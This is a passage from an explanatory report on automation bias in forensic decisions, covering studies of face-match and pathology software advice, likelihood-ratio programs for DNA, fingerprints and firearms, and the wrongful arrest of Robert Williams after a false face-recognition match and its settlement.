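A reviewer may also defer to a source because of its reputation. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, using an opinion from a supposed super-recogniser, a person with exceptional ability to recognise faces. The participants were 195 members of the public, recruited online, who watched 36 short videos made to resemble security footage of men walking down a corridor. After each video, they read that a super-recogniser had judged the next photograph to match the man in the video, had judged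 it not to match, or had not seen it. They then saw the photograph and decided for themselves whether it matched.

| Statement | Right when the photograph showed the same man | Right when it showed someone else |
|---|---|---|
| "Match" | 84% | 76% |
| No opinion | 82% | 79% |
| "No match" | 76% | 83% |

(The percentages follow from the published average scores out of six.)

A wrong "no match" opinion clearly caused people to miss true matches, and a correct one helped them reject the wrong man. A wrong "match" opinion lowered accuracy by about three points compared with no opinion, but the difference was not significant.

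A capable colleague's opinion is relevant to whether two images show the same person, although Curley and colleagues call its influence contextual bias. Such an opinion is closer to a match label, which Howard and colleagues found about equally persuasive whether it came from a person or a computer.

The researchers also gave everyone a standard test of face memory and found no sign that people with higher scores resisted the opinion better. This is weak evidence about expertise. Only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser. The test scores also did not predict overall accuracy in the main task, so they could hardly show whether people who were good at that task resisted the opinion better. Participants also had to remember a face from a video, whereas an examiner can compare two images side by side.

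Clearer footage raised people's overall accuracy from about 78% to 82%, but did not significantly reduce the influence of the opinion. The researchers suggest that the two quality levels may have been too similar to reveal a difference.

### Pathologists who abandoned right judgements

Medical researchers have looked more closely at how experienced specialists use software on images. For *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 people who worked in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an estimate from a working AI system. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

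The researchers counted an assessment as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the software, participants moved their earlier estimate across that threshold to agree with the software. This corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of the 560.

The software still improved the estimates on average. Without a time limit, the typical distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points. An aid can therefore make specialists' estimates more accurate overall while causing more wrong decisions at a critical threshold than it prevents.

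The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the software was right or the participant had already been wrong. The rate must have been higher among cases where the participant was initially right and the software was wrong. If there had been 140 such cases, for example, participants would have followed the wrong advice in 27% of them.

However, some of the 38 changes might have happened without the software. People's estimates vary between attempts, especially near a threshold, and no comparison group repeated the task unaided.

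Rosbach and colleagues also gave participants a 10-second countdown on half of the images. Participants abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it. Across all images, participants moved slightly closer to the software's estimate when rushed. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. As in the face experiment with disappearing images, time pressure increased the use of advice without a detectable rise in how often people accepted errors. Both studies recorded too few of these errors to establish whether time pressure makes them more frequent.

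More experienced participants relied on the software less. Reliance fell by about 0.06 on the same scale with each step up in experience, from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15. The scale measures movement towards both good and bad advice, so the result shows that experienced staff held more firmly to their own estimates, but it does not show that they were better at recognising the software's mistakes.

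Forensic examiners probably share this vulnerability. The participants were specialists doing a visual task from their own profession, and some abandoned a correct judgement after seeing a wrong one. The screen also marked the cells that the software had detected, much as an AFIS can mark the minutiae it has paired between two prints. Both displays direct attention to the features that support the software's answer.

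The rate does not apply directly to fingerprint comparison, because it depends on how often this particular system was wrong, on the 25% threshold and on a task in which participants adjusted a number. Fingerprint examiners can answer "inconclusive" and often have a colleague verify an identification, which might make errors rarer. But a similar print from the wrong person, returned by a database search, may be harder for them to recognise as an error than a bad cell count is for a pathologist.

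## Software that calculates evidential strength or drafts findings

In the experiments so far, software suggested an answer and a person decided how strongly the evidence supported it. Programs for DNA mixtures, and a smaller number for fingerprints, cartridge cases and voices, calculate that strength themselves as a ratio. A reviewer can check a "match" label by looking at the two faces again, but an analyst has no similarly simple way to check a ratio, because the same DNA sample can produce ratios as different as 24 and 1.2 million.

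### What a likelihood ratio measures

Suppose police find a type AB bloodstain at a crime scene, and a suspect also has type AB blood. Neumann (2019), in *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, works through a similar example, assuming that 4% of Americans have that type. The stain was certain to be AB if the suspect left it, but had a 4% chance of being AB if someone else did. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 0.04, or 25. For type O, which 44% of people have, it would be 2.3.

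The ratio does not give the chance that the suspect left the stain. That also depends on the other evidence, through a rule that *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) sets out:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

If a suspect is one of 100 people equally likely to have left a stain, a likelihood ratio of 25 raises the odds that he left it from 1:99 to 25:99, a probability of about 20%. A prosecutor who told the jury that he was 25 times more likely to have left it than not would be committing the prosecutor's fallacy.

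The starting odds matter even more after a database search. In the earlier example of a search through 10 million entries, a ratio of 10,000 would raise each person's odds to only about 1 to 2,000.

An examiner's verbal conclusion also has a likelihood ratio. In the study by Hicklin and colleagues, fingerprint examiners were roughly 300 times more likely to declare an identification when the prints shared a source than when they did not. *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (2024) reports similar calculations for several forensic fields. The highest value for an identification was 376, for fingerprints, which the article presents as a rough estimate. DNA software, by contrast, often reports ratios in the millions.

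### How a DNA mixture program works

A forensic laboratory examines about 20 places in the genome, called loci, where people carry different variants. An instrument shows each variant as a peak, and a taller peak means more DNA. One person produces one or two peaks at each locus. Two people can produce up to four, but some may overlap. When there is little DNA, real peaks can be hard to tell from background noise.

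The analyst first decides how many people contributed to the DNA sample. This can be unclear, since three peaks at a locus could come from two people or three. Software may also supply this number, and Hefetz lists predicting it among the forensic uses of AI. According to the review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, recent versions of STRmix, a widely used program, can allow for uncertainty between two consecutive numbers of contributors.

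Many programs also need a threshold height below which they ignore a peak. The analyst then sets two competing propositions, for example that the DNA came from the suspect and an unknown person, or that it came from two unknown people.

The program tests many combinations of genotypes (the pairs of variants that people could carry) to see how well each explains the peaks. In simplified form, its result at one locus is

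likelihood ratio = probability, given the peaks, that a contributor has the suspect's genotype / share of the population with that genotype

If the probability is 60% and 5% of people have the genotype, the ratio is 12. If the probability is instead 0.1%, the ratio is 1/50, which counts against the suspect having contributed. The program multiplies the ratios from all the loci, so a ratio of 2 at each of 21 loci gives about 2 million.

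Finally, the analyst checks the result against the profile. If the suspect has several variants that are missing from the peaks, yet the program's result strongly supports his presence, something has probably gone wrong. The expert also decides how to present the ratio in court, as *When algorithms testify* notes.

Analysts can introduce mistakes before the calculation starts. Under New York City's instructions for STRmix, they correct certain values by hand in a text file and save it over the original. A typing error there could give the program the wrong profile, and the resulting ratio might look normal. Faults in the program are harder for an analyst to find, partly because some vendors keep their source code secret. Cole and Sola (2025), in *First impressions matter*, describe long court battles over defence experts' access to the code.

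The final check should catch a result that clearly points in the wrong direction, but it is much less useful for catching one that is thousands of times too large in the right direction.

### One sample, two very different ratios

Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a real case in which two programs analysed the same sample. A man in California faced a drug possession charge, and the laboratory tested DNA from two drug packages at his request. On one package, both programs favoured the proposition that he had not contributed, but STRmix gave a ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

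If the other evidence had made the odds 10 to 1 that the man's DNA was on the package, the STRmix result would have reduced the probability to about 29%, and TrueAllele's lower figure would have reduced it to about 1 in 120,000. An analyst who looked at the profile and agreed that it pointed away from him could still have accepted either number. Spread evenly over 21 loci, the two results are factors of only about 1.2 and 1.9 per locus.

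Thompson examined each locus and traced the gap to differences in the programs' modelling, thresholds and estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed. He also criticised TrueAllele for using an ad hoc procedure to assign ratios at some loci.

TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, and two colleagues disagreed. In their *Commentary on* Thompson's article (Perlin, Butt and Wilson, 2024), they attributed the gap to the amount of data. TrueAllele doesn't need a height threshold and used 210 peaks, whereas STRmix used 24, with a threshold of 40 units. They defended the procedure that Thompson had called ad hoc, saying that it came from a validation study. They also reran STRmix at other thresholds:

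| Threshold | Peaks used | STRmix ratio in favour of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 (the original analysis) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |

The reruns support their explanation, since STRmix came close to TrueAllele's lower figure once it had more data. But they also support Thompson's wider point that these ratios depend on debatable assumptions. Changing one setting moved the result from about 3 to 30 million. The ratio also fell when the number of peaks rose from 38 to 54, so more data did not always produce a stronger result.

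Lowering the threshold helps only if the extra peaks are real DNA and not noise, which a laboratory has to establish by testing samples of known origin. An analyst who instead tries several thresholds on a case cannot properly choose between them based on the resulting ratios. Nobody can say which program was closer to the truth here, because the real contributors are unknown. The prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge because of the DNA evidence, and the man accepted a plea agreement before trial.

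Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2024) disputed five points in another *Commentary On* the article. Their group included John Buckleton, one of the developers of STRmix.

Such large gaps may be unusual. In *A tale of two PG systems* (2024), researchers ran both programs on 48 mock casework samples containing DNA from two to four people. For about 91% of contributors, the programs agreed on whether the result was supportive, non-supportive or inconclusive. But results in the same category can still differ greatly in size. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that STRmix and a third program, EuroForMix, have generally given ratios within a factor of ten of each other on mixtures.

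All of this work compares programs with each other. Neither Thompson's case study nor the comparison on mock samples tested whether analysts would notice a wrong ratio, so the size of any automation bias here is unknown.

### FRStat and look-alike fingerprints

Statistical software is much rarer in fingerprint work. Cole and Sola interviewed 21 people with relevant expertise, who attributed this to a shortage of fingerprint data for research and a lack of demand from the laboratories that buy AFIS software. One program that reached casework is FRStat. Swofford and Champod (2022) report in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* that the US Army's crime laboratory stopped using the term "identification" in 2015 and adopted FRStat in 2017. Swofford had led the software's development.

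An examiner uses FRStat after concluding that a mark and a print correspond. The examiner annotates between 5 and 15 corresponding features, and the program scores their similarity. It then uses reference data to estimate the percentage of mated pairs that would score lower and the percentage of non-mated pairs that would score higher, and divides the first by the second. If the percentages are 10% and 0.01%, the result is 1,000.

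The laboratory's reports presented this number as how many times more probable the observed correspondence was if the prints shared a source than if they did not. Neumann objects that FRStat does not calculate this. A likelihood ratio compares the probability of the observed score under each proposition, whereas FRStat compares the chances of lower and higher scores. The two methods can favour opposite conclusions, and in his simulations FRStat's kind of ratio generally overstated the evidence.

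FRStat also ignores how rare the features in a particular mark are. Neumann compares this to reporting that two blood samples have the same type without saying which type. About 38% of random pairs share a type, so every match would get a ratio of 2.6. That is slightly too high for type O and far too low for type AB.

His third objection concerns high scores between different people's prints, which matter most to an innocent suspect. FRStat's developers fitted a curve to scores from randomly paired prints. For 15 features, the curve predicted that 0.07% of pairs from different people would score above zero, but 5 of the developers' own 2,000 reference pairs (0.25%) did. The program would therefore understate the risk of a false identification at such scores.

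The developers also tested FRStat on look-alikes. They searched about 100 marks against more than 100 million prints and scored each mark against the closest wrong candidate. For marks from the delta, an area where ridges meet from three directions, Neumann gives these results:

| Features marked | Wrong candidates with a ratio above 100 | Above 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0% |
| 8 | 19% | 0% |
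| 11 | 18% | 4% |
| 13 | 6% | 4% |
| 15 | 6% | 6% |

Neumann concludes that FRStat would be riskier than examiners' own judgement, for which he cites an error rate of about 1%. This comparison puts FRStat at an unfair disadvantage because the 1% rate does not come from equally misleading pairs of prints. Agencies in the Chinese proficiency test had error rates far above 1% on close non-matches. Even a perfectly calculated likelihood ratio would sometimes be high for the closest of 100 million non-matching prints. The results still show that a ratio in the thousands gives little protection to someone whom a database search has singled out.

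The examiner forms an opinion before seeing the ratio that FRStat calculates, which is an advantage of its place in the procedure. But the ratio depends on features that the same examiner chose. In the Mayfield case, FRStat would have scored all 15 minutiae that Terry Green charted, including the five he wrongly saw in the mark, and a high ratio could have looked like independent confirmation of his mistake.

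Neumann considers FRStat useful for research but dangerous in casework. A newer method from the AFIS vendor IDEMIA is designed to account for how rare the features are. *Likelihood Ratio Model in AFIS* (Ray, 2025) describes how the software distorts the suspect's print to create 500,000 artificial marks, does the same with prints from the 99 closest fingers in the database, and compares both sets with the real mark. In tests with 8 to 13 minutiae, between 9% and 22% of close non-matches had a likelihood ratio above 1, which favours a common source. Ray concluded that an identification required a higher threshold and that the method needed a full validation study. The tests did not measure how examiners would respond to the ratio.

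### Firearm examiners and a computer score

Examiners could check a program's answer against their own judgement if they could judge the strength of evidence well. Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues (2020), in *Firearm examination*, compared examiners' judgements with a program's. They collected 73 sets of answers from firearm examiners on five continents, nearly all qualified. The analysis covered 48 comparisons of cartridge cases, the metal shells a gun leaves behind. In 36 comparisons, the same gun had fired the questioned case and the two reference cases.

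The examiners and a computer program separately compared two kinds of mark: impressions from the breech face, which the cartridge case presses against when the gun fires, and dents from the firing pin.

| Error | Program | Examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Different guns judged the same, breech face | 8.3% (1 of 12) | 13.8% |
| Different guns judged the same, firing pin | 0% (0 of 12) | 12.7% |
| Same gun judged different, breech face | 5.6% (2 of 36) | 4.6% |
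| Same gun judged different, firing pin | 5.6% (2 of 36) | 4.7% |

The program made proportionally fewer false matches, but 12 comparisons are too few to establish its error rate. Examiners could also say that a mark had no usable features, an option the program lacked. When they said they would report a comparison as inconclusive in casework, their underlying judgement was right about 80% of the time.

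The examiners also rated how strongly the marks supported their answer. These ratings correlated only weakly with the program's scores for cartridge cases from the same gun (0.38 for breech-face marks and 0.32 for firing-pin marks), and almost not at all for cases from different guns. An examiner's sense of the strength of evidence would therefore be a poor check on such a program's number, although the weak correlation does not show whether the ratings or the scores were wrong.

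Examiners were wrong much more often than most of their ratings implied, which is more direct evidence against those ratings. Twenty-one of the answer sets used a numerical scale, on which "strong support" meant a likelihood ratio of at least 1,000. Because there were three times as many same-gun comparisons as different-gun ones, a well-calibrated examiner who chose that rating for a match should be wrong no more than about once in 3,000 times.

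The examiners never saw the program's scores, so this study did not test automation bias. The researchers also had them judge only marks that the program could measure, and scratched out another prominent kind of mark. Examiners could also use that kind of mark in casework, which might make them more accurate.

The program produced similarity scores because the researchers had too few cartridge cases to calculate reliable likelihood ratios. Baiker-Sørensen, Alberink and colleagues, in *Automated interpretation of firearm mark comparison results*, describe a system that does calculate likelihood ratios. But examiners may struggle to assess its results. Krishnan and Hofmann (2021), in *Hierarchical Decision Ensemble(s)*, point out that examiners generally lack the statistical training to interpret such models, and propose letting them check each stage of the calculation against the corresponding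 stage of their own visual comparison.

### Whether examiners should adjust the result

Morrison (2022), in *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, argues that practitioners should report a validated system's output directly. He works in forensic voice comparison, where software can measure two recordings and calculate a likelihood ratio. He accepts that people must still choose the data for training and testing the system, but they do so before analysing the recordings in the case, so they cannot know which side their choices will favour. The rest of the process is automatic. He argues that practitioners who then combine the output with their own impressions reintroduce bias, while the technology makes their conclusion falsely appear scientifically valid. In a survey published in 2019, most practitioners who used such systems combined the output with their own judgement.

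Others, including Ray in the case of fingerprint software, regard the examiner's opinion as the evidence and the ratio as support for it. A good practical argument for this view is that programs leave things out. FRStat scores only the features that an examiner has marked as corresponding, so differences between the prints do not count against a match. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) objects to presenting a single number without an assessment of its uncertainty. If that assessment is not possible, the article recommends helping the court reach its own interpretation.

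The Mayfield case shows both the value and the weakness of relying on the examiner. The FBI's examiners noticed the part of the mark that did not fit Mayfield's print, which a program like FRStat would have left out of its calculation, but they explained it away. The firearm examiners' overconfidence suggests that personal adjustments could make a well-tested ratio less accurate. An examiner who has already seen the ratio may also count it twice, as can happen with a match label.

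Direct reporting fails when the system is unsuitable for the case. In New South Wales in 2017, a practitioner used a system to compare voices but reported no tests of how it performed under the conditions of the case. Researchers later tested the same set-up and found that it performed very poorly. Morrison insists on validation, which would rule out such a report. Validation would also help with samples like the one in the California drug case, where two programs' results differed by a factor of 50,000. The court could not have learned of that difference from either program's unadjusted output, and an examiner's intuition could not have resolved it.

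But the protection against bias that Morrison describes depends on analysts making their choices before they see the result. The STRmix reruns show how much an analyst could change a likelihood ratio by adjusting a setting afterward. The protection is even weaker for FRStat, because the examiner marks corresponding features while looking at both prints.

These failures are a reason to keep the calculation separate from the examiner's observations. The examiner could fix the settings beforehand, report the ratio unchanged along with the system's error rates on similar samples, and describe any important feature that the program does not measure. If the input was wrong or the sample was unlike those used in validation, the examiner should withhold the ratio instead of correcting it by intuition. A formula can still include human judgement. When researchers statistically combined ratings from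 81 listeners with the output of an automatic voice system, overall accuracy barely improved, but the system's four errors became smaller.

### Language models that read the evidence

A seized phone can hold more messages than an investigator has time to read. Researchers have therefore explored using language models as "investigative assistants" that summarise case files and analyse written evidence, according to *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026). Some have also used them to infer a writer's age or gender. A written summary is harder to test than a likelihood ratio, which is a single number that can be tested against samples of known origin, because a summary may contain dozens of separate claims and leave out many others.

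The best-known risk is hallucination, when a model produces false or unsupported statements. *Scout* (2025), which presents a tool for finding digital evidence, builds on work by Scanlon and colleagues, who assessed ChatGPT for digital investigations and recommended close human supervision and proofreading of everything it produced. Models have improved greatly since then, but *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* still describes those that run on an investigator's own computer as highly prone to hallucination. Investigators may prefer these models because sending confidential case files to an online service is risky.

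Proofreading only works if the analyst compares the summary with the original files, and even then it is better at catching false statements than omissions. Suppose a model searches 50,000 messages, flags 200 and misses five important ones. An analyst who reads all 200 can reject every false lead but will find none of the five the model missed. A random sample of 500 unflagged messages would have about a 5% chance of including even one of them.

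The model's error rate therefore does not measure how many mistakes would end up in a forensic report. To find that out, researchers would need to give working analysts summaries with known false statements and omissions, and compare their findings with those of analysts who read the same files without the model.

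## From a face search to a wrongful arrest

A face search can start a series of decisions that each seem to confirm the one before. The software returns a man who resembles the offender. An examiner or detective agrees that the faces look alike and passes on his name. Police put his photograph in a line-up, and a witness picks him because he resembles the offender. The police can now cite both a face match and an identification, though both may be due to the same resemblance.

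### Why the witness adds so little

A photo line-up mixes the suspect's photograph with those of "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. It works as a test because an innocent suspect should look no more like the offender than the fillers do. A face search undermines the test by selecting the suspect for his resemblance to the offender.

Suppose that witnesses pick the offender 60% of the time when he is in a six-photo line-up, and pick somebody half the time when he isn't. If police found an innocent suspect through a car registration, he would attract about a sixth of the mistaken choices, so witnesses would pick him about 8% of the time. An identification would be about seven times as likely if the suspect was guilty than if he was innocent. An innocent look-alike found by a face search might attract most of the mistaken choices. If witnesses picked him, say, 40% of the time,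 the ratio would fall to 1.5. If each suspect had a 5% chance of being the offender before the line-up, an identification would raise it to about 27% for the suspect found through the car registration, but only 7% for the look-alike.

A witness who saw the crime can at least draw on a memory of the offender, but someone who has only seen the security video is giving another opinion about the same images the software analyzed.

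### The search that found Robert Williams

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him, says in its case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, that this was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face match. The court papers include sworn testimony, but also his lawyers' allegations and reports by experts they hired.

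On 2 October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security video showed him from above, with a baseball cap shading his face. In *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023), King, a biometrics researcher, estimated that the image used for the search had only 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that some software could work reliably with about 35 if the face was well lit, unobstructed and facing the camera.

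In March 2019, Detroit police sent three stills to the Michigan State Police. Examiner Jennifer Coulson chose one, cropped out the other people and ran three searches. Two of them used a state database of about 49 million images, large enough to contain many look-alikes.

| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank One algorithm, state database | 243 candidates, with an expired licence photograph of Williams in ninth place |
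| NEC algorithm, state database | 243 candidates, none of them Williams |
| FBI system | No candidates |

Williams's current licence photograph was also in the state database but appeared on neither list. King considered this an obvious warning sign. The newer photograph was probably taken closer to the date of the theft, so it should have matched at least as well if Williams was the thief. Williams's absence from the NEC list means less, because that algorithm dated from about 2011 and King doubted it could handle such a poor image. He suspected that image quality also explained the FBI result, but nobody established the reason.

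In *The videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), Coulson testified that she knew the software listed the most similar faces first. She could see a score beneath each photograph but said she did not look at it. She usually compared about 25 candidates for a clear image and up to 150 for a poor one, but could not recall how many she had compared in this case. She knew Williams was missing from the NEC list but did nothing with that information. She did not check whether the photograph came from his current licence, and no protocol required her to check whether his other photographs matched.

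In her notes, Coulson rated the image "poor" and described eight of 13 facial features as at least partly obstructed or not fully visible. She described the other five as apparently consistent with Williams. Nearly four years later, she testified that she had "liked where the tips of his ears hit", although she had listed the ears as not fully visible in her notes. She may have read detail from the clear face into the blurred one, as Terry Green did with the fingerprints in the Mayfield case. But one ear was partly visible, and her memory may have changed.

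Coulson then emailed her report to a senior colleague for review, without the candidate lists or her notes on the obstructed features. The colleague approved it four minutes later. The report stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. Detroit's crime intelligence unit forwarded it to the detective without comparing the faces.

### The line-up and the arrest

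A Shinola salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). But Shinola did not want to force its employees to appear in court, and none took part in a line-up. Detective Donald Bussa turned instead to Katherine Johnston, a security contractor who had only watched the video. In July 2019, she compared six photographs with a still she had brought, and picked Williams.

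Kovera's *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (2023) identified several problems with this procedure. Johnston already knew that a face search had produced a suspect, although the court papers disagree about which detective told her. Bussa knew which photograph showed Williams and stayed in the room. The fillers did not come from a face search, so they probably looked less like the thief than Williams did. Johnston also took seven minutes to decide, whereas accurate witnesses usually decide within seconds.

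Johnston's task would have been difficult even without these problems. Kovera, a psychologist, cites an experiment by Megreya and Burton in which people compared a person standing in front of them with ten photographs of other people, and wrongly picked one in 37.8% of cases. Johnston had only a dark image of a partly hidden face. Her choice, Coulson's comparison and the software's ranking were all based on the same video.

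Bussa wrote his warrant request the same day, stating that facial recognition "came back with a hit" and that Johnston had identified Williams. According to the complaint, he did not mention that she had not witnessed the theft, that the image was poor or that the matching licence had expired. He also left out evidence pointing away from Williams. Police had a licence plate with no connection to him from other shop thefts, which Bussa believed the same thief had probably committed.

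A sergeant who worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience approved the request. A prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the warrant without seeing the video. Nobody had asked Williams where he was during the theft. The complaint says he was driving home from work, outside Detroit.

Police arrested Williams outside his home on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When officers questioning him showed him a still from the video, he held it up beside his face, and they realised he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dismissed the charge two weeks after the arrest.

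### How much of this was automation bias

Each person's decision has several possible explanations:

| Person | Possible influence of the software | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | The ranking put Williams near the top of a long list | Poor image; no rule requiring her to check his other photographs |
| Second reviewer | The search had already selected the pair of faces | Trust in a colleague; no candidate lists or notes |
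| Detective | He described a lead as a "hit" | No training in face searches; little other investigation |
| Security contractor | She knew that a face search had produced a suspect | Poor image; the detective's presence |

The evidence that the software biased the examiner, Coulson, is weak. Williams was the ninth candidate, so she did not simply accept the top one. She said she ignored the scores, but they could still have influenced her. The professionals Ng tested distrusted the software's labels, yet the labels affected their answers. The Michigan State Police kept no written comparisons for candidates whom examiners rejected, so we cannot tell from the records how carefully Coulson considered the others.

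The case for automation bias is stronger later in the investigation, when people did less checking and treated the result as more certain. But by then two human examiners had also endorsed the lead, and in the experiment by Howard and colleagues, people followed labels attributed to a human as readily as those attributed to a computer. Bussa may have trusted the examiners more than the software, and he may also have wanted to close an old theft case quickly, but his warrant request does not show what influenced him.

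Errors in the software are a separate problem from people's trust in it. King cites 2019 NIST tests in which false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. His own research found higher false positive rates for African Americans. Williams is Black, as the thief appeared to be, so his risk of a false match may already have been higher before anyone looked at the list.

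Incomplete disclosure prevented others from catching the false match, though it did not cause it. The magistrate knew about the search but not about its weaknesses. A defendant who never learns of the search cannot ask how many candidates it returned or whether other photographs of him failed to match.

### The 2024 settlement

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The city did not admit liability. The agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), also set rules for each stage of an investigation:

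- Police may request a face search only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a lead. The accompanying paperwork must describe defects in the image and say how many other photographs of the person the database holds, with their dates.
- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence besides the face search points to the suspect.
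- Only people who saw the offender in person may view a line-up. An officer who does not know which photograph shows the suspect must present them one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the search.
- Police may not make an arrest or request a warrant based only on a face search and a line-up.

The last rule addresses the false independence by stopping police from counting one resemblance twice. The requirement for other evidence before a line-up is just as important. The agreement also bans the use in line-ups of photographs derived from a face search. Read literally, that ban would not have protected Williams, because the search returned his expired licence photograph and Bussa used the current one.

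The examiners' part of the process changed less. The second examiner must corroborate the lead, but the rules do not require hiding the first examiner's choice from that person.

When prosecutors file charges in a case that involved a face search, the investigating officer must give them the lead report. Police and prosecutors must also tell defence lawyers when they used facial recognition as evidence, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

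### Arrests reported in 2026

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after facial recognition software matched him to the suspect. His lawsuit accuses the detective, Ryan Kilmer, of relying on the match alone and failing to verify his identity adequately. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Police could have looked for evidence of his whereabouts before arresting him.

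On 6 November 2026, a federal judge allowed the suit to proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that, at this stage, the detective did not have qualified immunity, a legal protection for officials. The ruling does not establish that Kilmer relied only on the match. If he did, there were even fewer steps between the match and the arrest than in Detroit, because no witness made the match look stronger.

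A mistaken arrest can lead to a much longer detention than the 30 hours Williams spent in custody. In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old woman, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children. She spent six months in jail after what TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) describes as a facial recognition error. She is suing a detective and the city of Fargo, North Dakota, for $10 million. A database search can return someone who lives several states away from the crime, so police should check early whether the person was in the area.

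### What police say, and what their policies require

Police defend face searches as a source of leads they could not otherwise get. King criticizes the Detroit investigation but agrees that the technology is powerful, because it can search 49 million photographs in minutes. The New York Police Department reported that 9,850 requests in 2019 produced 2,510 possible matches, including matches in 68 murder cases. These figures suggest that searches often give detectives someone to investigate, but a possible match does not necessarily solve the case. To measure the benefit, a department would need to record how many leads were confirmed by other evidence and estimate how many of those cases it would have solved anyway.

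Police also say that their rules prevent officers from treating a lead as an identification. Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, estimated that the software used by itself would misidentify people about 96% of the time. That is not a measured error rate, but it shows how heavily the defence of the software depends on what officers do with a lead.

Those rules have not always worked. Bussa called the lead a "hit" despite the warning on the report. In April 2019, Detroit began requiring a second examiner to review leads, but did not apply the rule to earlier searches. In September, it banned face searches for non-violent thefts, yet officers arrested Williams more than three months later. Florence's policy also treats a match only as a lead, according to Osorio's complaint.

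A "lead only" policy can also fail when officers believe they have followed it. It requires them to find more evidence, and Bussa did obtain an identification. But it protects a suspect only if it requires evidence that doesn't depend on his resemblance to the offender, such as phone location records, a licence plate or stolen goods.

### Training

In *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), the US Government Accountability Office found that all seven federal law enforcement agencies it examined had started using outside face search services without requiring training. Staff ran about 60,000 searches while no training was required. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 people who had used one service had completed training. By April 2023, two of the seven agencies required training.

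These figures do not cover the city police who investigated Williams and Osorio, and more recent evidence about local forces comes mainly from lawsuits. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) describes a wrongful-arrest suit in Reno, Nevada, that raises questions about police training and reliance on a private security system. Detroit's settlement gave the police department a year to train detectives in units that use face searches. It also required the department to cover its face search and line-up rules in annual training for all officers.

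The Williams case suggests that agencies need to train detectives as well as the people who run searches. Coulson had received face comparison training from the FBI, a private company and her own agency. According to the complaint, Bussa had received no training in how face searches work or how to judge a lead. But Coulson's training did not stop her from producing a lead from a very poor image. King recommends using software to reject images below a set quality, a check that would not depend on an examiner's judgement.

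### Why the known cases do not give an error rate

King counted five documented wrongful arrests by May 2023, all of Black men. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (June 2026) put the number at over a dozen. The increase could mean police are making more mistakes, using the software more often or facing more scrutiny from lawyers and journalists.

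Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many arrests followed face searches. Twelve wrongful arrests would be 1% of 1,200 arrests, but only 0.01% of 120,000. Even with that total, the known cases would give only a minimum rate, because a wrongful arrest is more likely to become known if the person can prove their innocence and finds out about the search. Someone without an alibi may plead guilty, and a lawyer who never hears about the search cannot identify it as the cause of the arrest.

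Detroit's settlement required an audit that could fill part of this gap. The department had to review every face search lead since February 2017 that preceded an arrest or warrant up to August 2023, and record whether independent evidence supported it. If none did, the department had to notify the prosecutor. The audit can uncover cases that never reached the news, but it measures how often police acted on weak evidence rather than how often they arrested the wrong person.

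## Recording a first judgement before the software's output is shown

An examiner who describes an image before opening the candidate list creates a record that the candidates could not have influenced, which makes any later changes visible. If Jennifer Coulson had done this with the Shinola video still, her notes might show whether she read any detail into it from Robert Williams's licence photograph. It is much less certain that recording a first judgement also helps people resist wrong output.

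### Evidence first, and limits on second thoughts

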